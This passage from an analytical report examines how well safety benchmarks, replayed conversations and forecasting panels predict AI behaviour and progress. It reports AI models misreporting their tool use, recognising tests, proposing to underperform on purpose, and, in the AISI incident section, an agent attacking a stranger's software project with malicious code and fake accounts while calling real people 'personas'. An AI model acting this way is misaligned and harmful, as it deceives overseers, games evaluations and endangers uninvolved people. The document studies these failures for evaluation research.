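The numbers grow tenfold from row to row because, when harm is rare, each clean reply lowers the odds by a fraction of about p_u − p_s. Halving the odds therefore takes roughly 0.69 / (p_u − p_s) prompts. Even a risky model with a harm rate of 0.001% would pass a 520-prompt test 99.5% of the time, so a pass gives the evaluator almost no evidence about which model they are testing.

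An institution should decide how far down the columns to go based on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as harmful as a needless delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the evaluator needs enough evidence to reduce them to 1 to 100. Existing benchmarks are large enough, or nearly so, to do this for a harm with a 1% rate. A 0.01% rate would require about 92,000 independent prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

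Kaur shows that one reproduced failure counts for more than a clean result only when the harm is rare, though critics of benchmarks sometimes conclude that it always does. At a rate of 0.1%, a single harmful reply among 520 raises the odds that the model is risky by a factor of 1.54, a bigger change than a clean result would bring. At 1%, 520 clean replies cut those odds almost fourteenfold. Even one harmful reply would then count in the model's favour, because a risky model should have produced about five.

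The calculation overstates how informative the tests are in two ways. First, the prompts in a benchmark are rarely independent, because people write many of them from the same templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between replies to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

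Second, the harm rate in the formula is the rate on the test prompts. Without a further assumption, a clean result on those prompts doesn't show how high the harm rate could be in use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

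Human red-teamers may do much better than a fixed list of prompts. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds that a model is risky ninefold. Achieving the same drop with passive prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. But a campaign that breaks 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones barely distinguishes the two, however impressive its success rate looks in a report. These percentages are invented. To get real ones, a laboratory would have to run its red-teamers against a model it already knows to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost none publish the result. A hundred probes from one expert, each adapted to the previous reply, also count as only one trial.

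The mathematics is simple and, as Kaur acknowledges, comes from a 1983 paper. The harm rates are uncertain because outsiders have very little information about how often released models misbehave.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI report real rates for ChatGPT. According to their automated graders, GPT-5.4 presented facts that its own reasoning marked as untrue in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in 4.6. For a harm as rare as extremist content, Kaur's formula implies that an evaluator would need about 30,000 clean prompts to halve the odds.

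Williams and colleagues worked at that scale, analysing about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 from August 2025 to March 2026. They replayed old conversations up to a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Unlike the prompts in a written test, these prompts are a sample of what users really ask, so the researchers don't have to guess which situations will cause trouble.

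They compared the replay method with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI already used. Both can be used to predict whether a given kind of disallowed content will become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the replay method was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

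Half of the six misses for Challenging Prompts came from extremist content. None of the models failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change between models. Meanwhile, the rate in actual use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. This is the weakness Kaur describes, in which a test finds no failures for a rare harm. Without the extremism cases, the replay method still leads, with 9 of 10 correct against 7, but a difference of two cases is weak evidence.

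The researchers also predicted the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad ordering right will have a high correlation.

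A harder test is to compare replaying conversations with a no-change forecast, which assumes each rate will stay where it was under the previous model and takes no work to make. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the result did not support it (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as support). Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues list, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

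Part of the reason is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like the model before it. Replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The larger changes matter more for a release decision, and a no-change forecast cannot predict them. For instance, replay predicted that the model would misreport what its software tools had done at a rate of 198 per 100,000, and the actual rate rose from 65 to 207.

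The worst error was the 21-fold underestimate mentioned earlier, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Assuming no change from the previous model would have been more accurate in this case, with an error of only about threefold, because the rate was 11.0 per 100,000 for that model and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their error to the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the live version of ChatGPT. They estimate that with a faithful copy their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed the problem, but only forecasts for later models can confirm that.

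The team took good but incomplete precautions against fooling themselves. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, and both corrections made their own method look worse by comparison. After the corrections, its advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting rates was just significant (p = 0.047), and they advise against treating that as confirmation.

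The results cover only part of what OpenAI's models do. The main study left out business customers, outside developers, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on the state of files and websites at the time. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had enough background information, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. This suggests that simulated sessions can be realistic, but it doesn't yet show that the forecasts for agents are accurate.

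If the developer has the conversations, replaying them lets a test measure harms a few orders of magnitude rarer, but it still misses the rarest catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a replay of 1 million.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this less certain. Bengio and colleagues list it among the main developments of 2025, when it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It also undermines the assumption in Kaur's formula that replies are independent. If a model behaves well throughout a test because it recognises the test, evaluators may learn little more from a thousand clean replies than from one.

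To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. This shows that a model can spot a test when asked, but not whether it would notice one unprompted.

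To measure how often the model recognized a test unprompted, the researchers searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Explicit reasoning about being evaluated appeared in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure, which may be the method's most useful property. Evaluators who can't replay real conversations have to account for test conversations that look quite unlike those of users.

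The effect on results is hard to predict. A model may behave better because it infers that someone is watching, or it may do worse on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 proposed answering physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. A model may also behave worse because it assumes the people around it are part of the exercise, as one did in a British government test in July 2026.

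### The Mythos 5 incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test of whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had access to the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its generally released models, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour.

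In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 submitted malicious code simply because it was mistaken about the maintainer. If so, better information should have stopped it. During a long task, software condenses the model's earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in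 the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers let it continue, it went on attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

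Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack.

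When Mythos 5 gave reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, they were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. They can't establish the cause without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

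For an institution choosing an evaluation method, the gap between the model's answers and its actions matters more than what causes the gap. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a benchmark that asks whether it is acceptable to attack a bystander. Such a benchmark might measure the model's stated judgement accurately and still fail to predict what the model does fifty steps into a difficult task. Question-and-answer tests are cheap and easy to score, so institutions are drawn to use them even for agents like Mythos 5, whose behaviour these tests describe worst.

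The follow-up experiments have their own weakness, because the environment was simulated and a model that suspected this was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it showed too much awareness of the simulation. They still recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. The original incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. A model that believes nobody can be hurt could therefore still harm real people.

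Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, did not attack in these experiments. AISI's researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved because of better training or because of such awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains the improvement, the newer models' clean results poorly predict how they will behave when nothing suggests a test.

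### What institutions could have known

An institution can be accused of ignoring accuracy only if it had some way to learn which method was more accurate. Eriksson and colleagues collected roughly 100 critical studies of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. Nearly 55% appeared in 2023 or later, but dozens came earlier, so doubts about benchmarks were available early on. But officials can't learn from a general critique of benchmarks what to use instead, and the OpenAI figures that compare two methods on the same outcome are less than six months old. A regulator who chose standard safety prompts in 2024 had no alternative with a better published record of predicting what models do after release.

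By late 2025, OpenAI itself had both the results of its Challenging Prompts for several models and logs of what those models had done after release. Other large developers with a chatbot presumably have similar records. Comparing test results with logs takes far less work than training a model, yet few companies have published such a comparison. This is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that avoid measuring outcomes, but some companies may have made the comparison and kept it private.

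Outsiders could have used the same method, but with less accurate results. Williams and colleagues also tried it on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Those forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour. Their typical error in predicting a rate was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own recent data. An independent evaluator could not check the accuracy of such forecasts unless the developer released the actual rates.

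Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for how institutions read tests that found no failures. The statistics have been in print since 1983, and a simple calculation shows that zero failures in 520 independent prompts is compatible with a harm rate as high as 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. A laboratory could easily state that limit. Yet Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers report on their models' safety and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. Without both, a reader can't work out what the test showed. The regulators and customers who accepted such reports could have asked for the missing numbers without waiting for new research.

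Since July 2026, developers have had some reason to add replay to their existing tests for predicting which common kinds of misbehaviour will get noticeably worse. They have no reason to drop adversarial prompts, which also show what a model will do under pressure. An institution that kept its old tests would not have lost much accuracy on average, because the no-change forecast did well. Nobody has yet measured how well either benchmarks or red-teaming predict rare and severe harms, so institutions have no measurements to support choosing between them on those grounds.

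## How accurate forecasting panels have been about AI

Critics such as Hanson regard forecasting as the accurate method that institutions neglect. Since 2022, several panels have assigned probabilities to AI progress, and the outcomes of enough of those forecasts are now known to check whether a government or laboratory lost much by ignoring them.

### Scoring a probability

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%. The event happened, so it counts as 1, and the Brier scores are:

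Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25, which is far better. If no system had reached gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the score they should expect is

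*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. The other term comes from real uncertainty about the event, which even a perfect forecaster can't remove. If someone correctly puts an event at 10%, it will still happen one time in ten, and they will then score 0.81. Because a single bad score proves little, researchers average scores over many questions and compare the average with what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions.

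### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the organisers published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

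Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the scores, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers four AI outcomes: olympiad gold and language models' scores on three benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models improved faster than almost anyone in it expected. Because the four misses share this cause, they are closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

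The AI experts may not have understood their field better than the generalists did, because specialists may simply expect more of their own technologies. The climate experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters, and this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate.

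Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two rules that anyone could apply: one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. The no-change rule had also nearly matched OpenAI's replay method in predicting GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. Both rules do well when most of the questions concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that don't happen, as many did here.

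Participants were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose scores would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. An institution would have gained a lot by consulting the tournament instead of the public, but very little if it had someone on staff who could extend a trend line.

### Forecasts for 2025

A panel looks more accurate when it forecasts over a shorter period and about quantities that change faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table gives the latest figure available around the time of the survey, the median forecast and the outcome.

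| Quantity | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
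| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue. It was less accurate only on public concern, which hardly changed. Epoch AI did not compare the forecasts with a trend line, which might have been just as accurate. The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and others thought developers would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

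The forecasters were mostly early in their careers and joined through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did no better than those who expected such machines later, so enthusiasm alone does not explain the group's accuracy in 2025, when fast AI progress could have favored optimistic forecasts.

Forecasts about dangerous capabilities were less accurate. OpenAI grades its models' capabilities in several risk areas, and the survey's organisers asked whether each grade would rise. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and OpenAI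 decided the outcomes. Still, a safety regulator would care more about these questions than most of the others in the survey.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest continuing effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as the kind of prominent people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at leading AI companies. The institute thus recruited them partly for their standing. It also surveys a group of superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, so the panel offers a rare chance to compare respectable forecasters with proven ones on the same questions. So far the two groups mostly agree.

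One of its questions led to a dispute over what the answers meant. The institute described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. This makes it possible to check forecasts on a vague question. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the figure was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23% for "rapid" while seeing no chance that the panel as a whole would judge progress rapid.

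According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* post, the institute corrected both the paper and the post, and a blogger called titotal, who had talked to the institute about the error, later published a full explanation of it. Meanwhile, the news site AIgazine reported that experts were putting "23% odds" on rapid progress. People can easily repeat a percentage without the question that produced it, so a panel's results can be very easy to read and still mislead. The error affected only this kind of question. Most of the panel's other questions ask for a number or a date that someone can later look up.

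The institute does not appear to have published an overall accuracy score for the panel. The closest substitute is an article by a panel member, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares some of the forecasts with what happened. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and Todd reports that it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd chose which forecasts to include, so his article does not fully measure the panel's accuracy, but the institute's own posts describe similar misses.

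In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. That was about five years earlier than predicted, but a reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

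In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The survey ran for three weeks, and before it closed METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

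Nearly all these capability errors run in the same direction, so a reader can partly correct for them. Todd attributes some of his own errors to treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%. On the recent trend, the equivalent rise would have been from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected for this and for his expectation that progress would slow down.

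### One early arrival

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar award, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's forecasts about them from August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

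It happened within a year. In September 2026, an OpenAI model settled the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, Scientific American reported. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He found it by working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Volunteers compiled it, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran it through several independent checkers. They certified it as correct on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

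The panel's median forecast of 60% did reasonably well by the usual measure, the Brier score, where lower is better. Because the event happened, the median scored 0.16. Experts who gave more than 81% scored below 0.04, and those who gave less than 30% scored above 0.49.

The surprise was the timing. The median forecast of a 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year if the chance of a solution is the same every year, because 0.94^15 is about 0.4. The implied chance for the first year was lower if the experts expected AI to keep improving. Todd had given 7% for the longer period to the end of 2027.

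Even a panel with perfect judgement would see about one in every 17 of its 6% forecasts come true. The early solution is much better evidence when compared with a rival forecast. If another forecaster had put the chance for that first year at 50%, the result would have been about eight times as likely under that forecast as under the panel's. The early solution can't establish how accurate the panel is on other subjects. The case against its capability forecasts rests on the early solution together with FrontierMath, the programming problems and METR's measure, where progress was also faster than the median expert expected.

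Other forecasters expected an even longer wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate for this kind of mathematical breakthrough was about 2054. A year before Alpöge's proof, 21 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. An official who wanted warning of what AI would do in mathematics would have done better to consult the expert panel than either of these, though the panel's forecast was also too late.

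### Which questions panels can answer

Panels have earned the most trust on questions that resolve within about a year and concern regularly measured quantities. Forecasts in general have a good record too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

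Such forecasts have also become much cheaper to get. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished only slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, a difference well within chance. An agency can therefore no longer easily cite the expense of hiring a panel as a reason to go without forecasts. But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cautions that nobody yet knows how well these programs do on less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Evaluators need answers to that kind of question, because a release decision depends on how much releasing the model would raise the chance of some harm.

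Most of the forecasts whose outcomes are known concern what AI can do, how much money it makes or how many people use it. None of the panels here predicted how often a particular model would misbehave, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of red-teaming or replayed conversations. A laboratory that used those methods to decide whether a model was fit to release was therefore not rejecting a forecasting method that had proved more accurate for that purpose. A government planning for the next few years of AI progress has less excuse for ignoring panels, although a trend line would have served it about as well.

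None of these records can support forecasts of rare catastrophes. Participants who did well on the tournament's short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly, so an institution can't use short-term scores to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe. That choice matters because the estimates can differ widely. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

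Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon. A 20% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.3% a year, so the concerned group would put the chance of a decade without a catastrophe at 97%, and the sceptics would put it at nearly 100%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore lower the odds that the concerned group is right by only about 3%. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the concerned group, but it would come too late to be useful.

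The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer when the probabilities are tiny. In a 2023 survey, the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as being struck by lightning.

The 22 participants tried to avoid the long wait by looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds most. The institute's expert panel has likewise begun to forecast smaller harms from AI, which should happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored. Accurate forecasts of those events would show who understands the early stages of AI risk. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from them would still require an argument about how the earlier events could lead to one, and no panel's record is yet evidence that it can get that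 step right.

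## Interviews, surveys and experiments on why accurate methods are turned down

An institution that ignored forecasting panels on AI lost little by doing so. American intelligence agencies provide a harder test of the claim. They built a forecasting method, obtained evidence that it was more accurate than their own reports, and hardly used it. Researchers later asked officials why.

### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

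In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, worked with IARPA, the agencies' research-funding body, to open a prediction market on the government's classified network. Staff traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Over its life the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

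The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, took on the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job of developing new ones, and the funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates, one or two a year.

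IARPA also paid for a forecasting tournament open to the public, which ended in 2015. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It asked volunteers for probabilities and gave more weight to the volunteers with the best records. In his talk *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock said that senior intelligence officials had opposed the tournament and that younger staff had pushed it through. The agencies circulated the project's training material, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

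### How much more accurate the market was

Intelligence reports usually express likelihood in words, which must be turned into numbers before the forecasts can be compared with a prediction market's. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that teams of leading specialists had written between 2012 and 2014. They posted each forecast as a question on the market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability implied for each question. Between one and four analysts answered each question.

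On average, the market's probability was 0.302 away from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the reports' implied probability was 0.416 away. Both overestimated how often events would happen.

| Probability given | Market: questions | Market: share that happened | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 33 | 3% | 19 | 21% |
| 20–40% | 35 | 11% | 29 | 3% |
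| 40–60% | 10 | 30% | 22 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 15 | 27% | 24 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 6 | 100% | 5 | 60% |

These shares imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% every time would have given an average error of 0.18, lower than either method's. This comparison slightly disadvantages both methods, because average error, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggerated forecasts. Placing every forecast at the middle of its band gives rough Brier scores of 0.14 for the market, 0.18 for answering 0% every time and 0.22 for the reports. Lower scores are better, so the market did better than a rule that requires no knowledge, and the reports did worse.

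The market had later news than the report, since the questions usually went up at least a month after the report came out. But its lead shrank as the delay grew, from 0.170 for delays of 10 to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50, which is the opposite of what we would expect if later news explained the lead. When the readers adjusted a report's forecast for events since publication, its error fell only from 0.416 to 0.394.

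A critic who re-analysed the data raised a more serious problem. The readers had given their own probabilities before opening each report, and these correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then inferred from it. The readers' own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's. So the reports may have scored badly partly because it is hard to turn official prose into numbers.

The defence is that some correlation is inevitable when both numbers concern the same events. Someone who copies temperatures from a weather website will produce figures that correlate with their own guesses, because summer is warmer than winter. A fairer check compares one reader's own forecasts with the numbers that other readers took from the same reports. That correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader, which suggests that personal views explain roughly 12% of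 the variation. Policymakers also have to interpret the prose, so a report that experienced analysts misread is not much use to them, whatever it was meant to say.

The market was therefore probably more accurate than the reports as people read them, though perhaps no more accurate than one experienced analyst who wrote down percentages. This makes cost a weaker excuse, because an agency that found a market too expensive could have had its analysts add percentages to the reports they were already writing.

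The comparison also fits poorly with the idea that institutions prefer whatever is easiest to read. Two or more readers answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. The market's price was far easier to read. Vague wording does, however, protect an author's reputation, since nobody can score a statement that the agencies "cannot rule out" an attack.

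The reports had value apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the report's probability after reading it, and in 32 of them the reader's forecast became more accurate. The report's explanation of what was driving events had apparently helped, even where its conclusion was wrong. Nobody proposed replacing the reports with the market, which would have lost this benefit, and Samotin and colleagues treat crowd forecasts as a complement to ordinary analysis.

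Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence agencies' prediction market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. They acknowledge that the test was not like for like. The project combined answers to a poll while the agencies ran a market, so the gap may reflect the way of combining forecasts as much as the forecasters' skill. The result therefore gives only limited support to the stronger claim, which people often repeat, that members of the public beat analysts with access to secrets by 30%.

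### The reasons officials gave

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals with first-hand knowledge of the market or the tournament between June 2021 and May 2022. They ranged from regional analysts to ambassadors, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers sorted the interviewees' answers into five explanations from earlier scholarship, and an answer could count towards more than one.

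| Explanation | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, or no office is responsible for them | 15 | 60% |
| Lack of interest: decision-makers don't find numerical probabilities useful | 14 | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 12 | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | 8% |

The differences among the top three are well within chance, so the table doesn't establish which mattered most.

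Some of the answers about bureaucratic politics closely fit the respectability claim. One interviewee could see why mid-level officials would be apprehensive, because scored forecasts "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another called the method disruptive because it gives junior and senior analysts equal weight, which is close to Hanson's argument about status. But the same category includes people who said only that no office had the job of running the market, and a programme can end for that reason however accurate or respectable it is. Samotin and colleagues describe only five interviewees who mentioned rank, criticism or aversion to risk, so the 60% figure is much too high as a measure of support for blame as the cause.

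The remedies that interviewees proposed are better evidence for the claim. Many wanted a senior "champion", ideally one with a budget, and one thought that other offices would want to use the forecasts if they appeared in the President's Daily Brief. Another argued that a few stories about forecasts that had shaped high-level decisions would persuade more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy. Fifteen of the 25 favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Some opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

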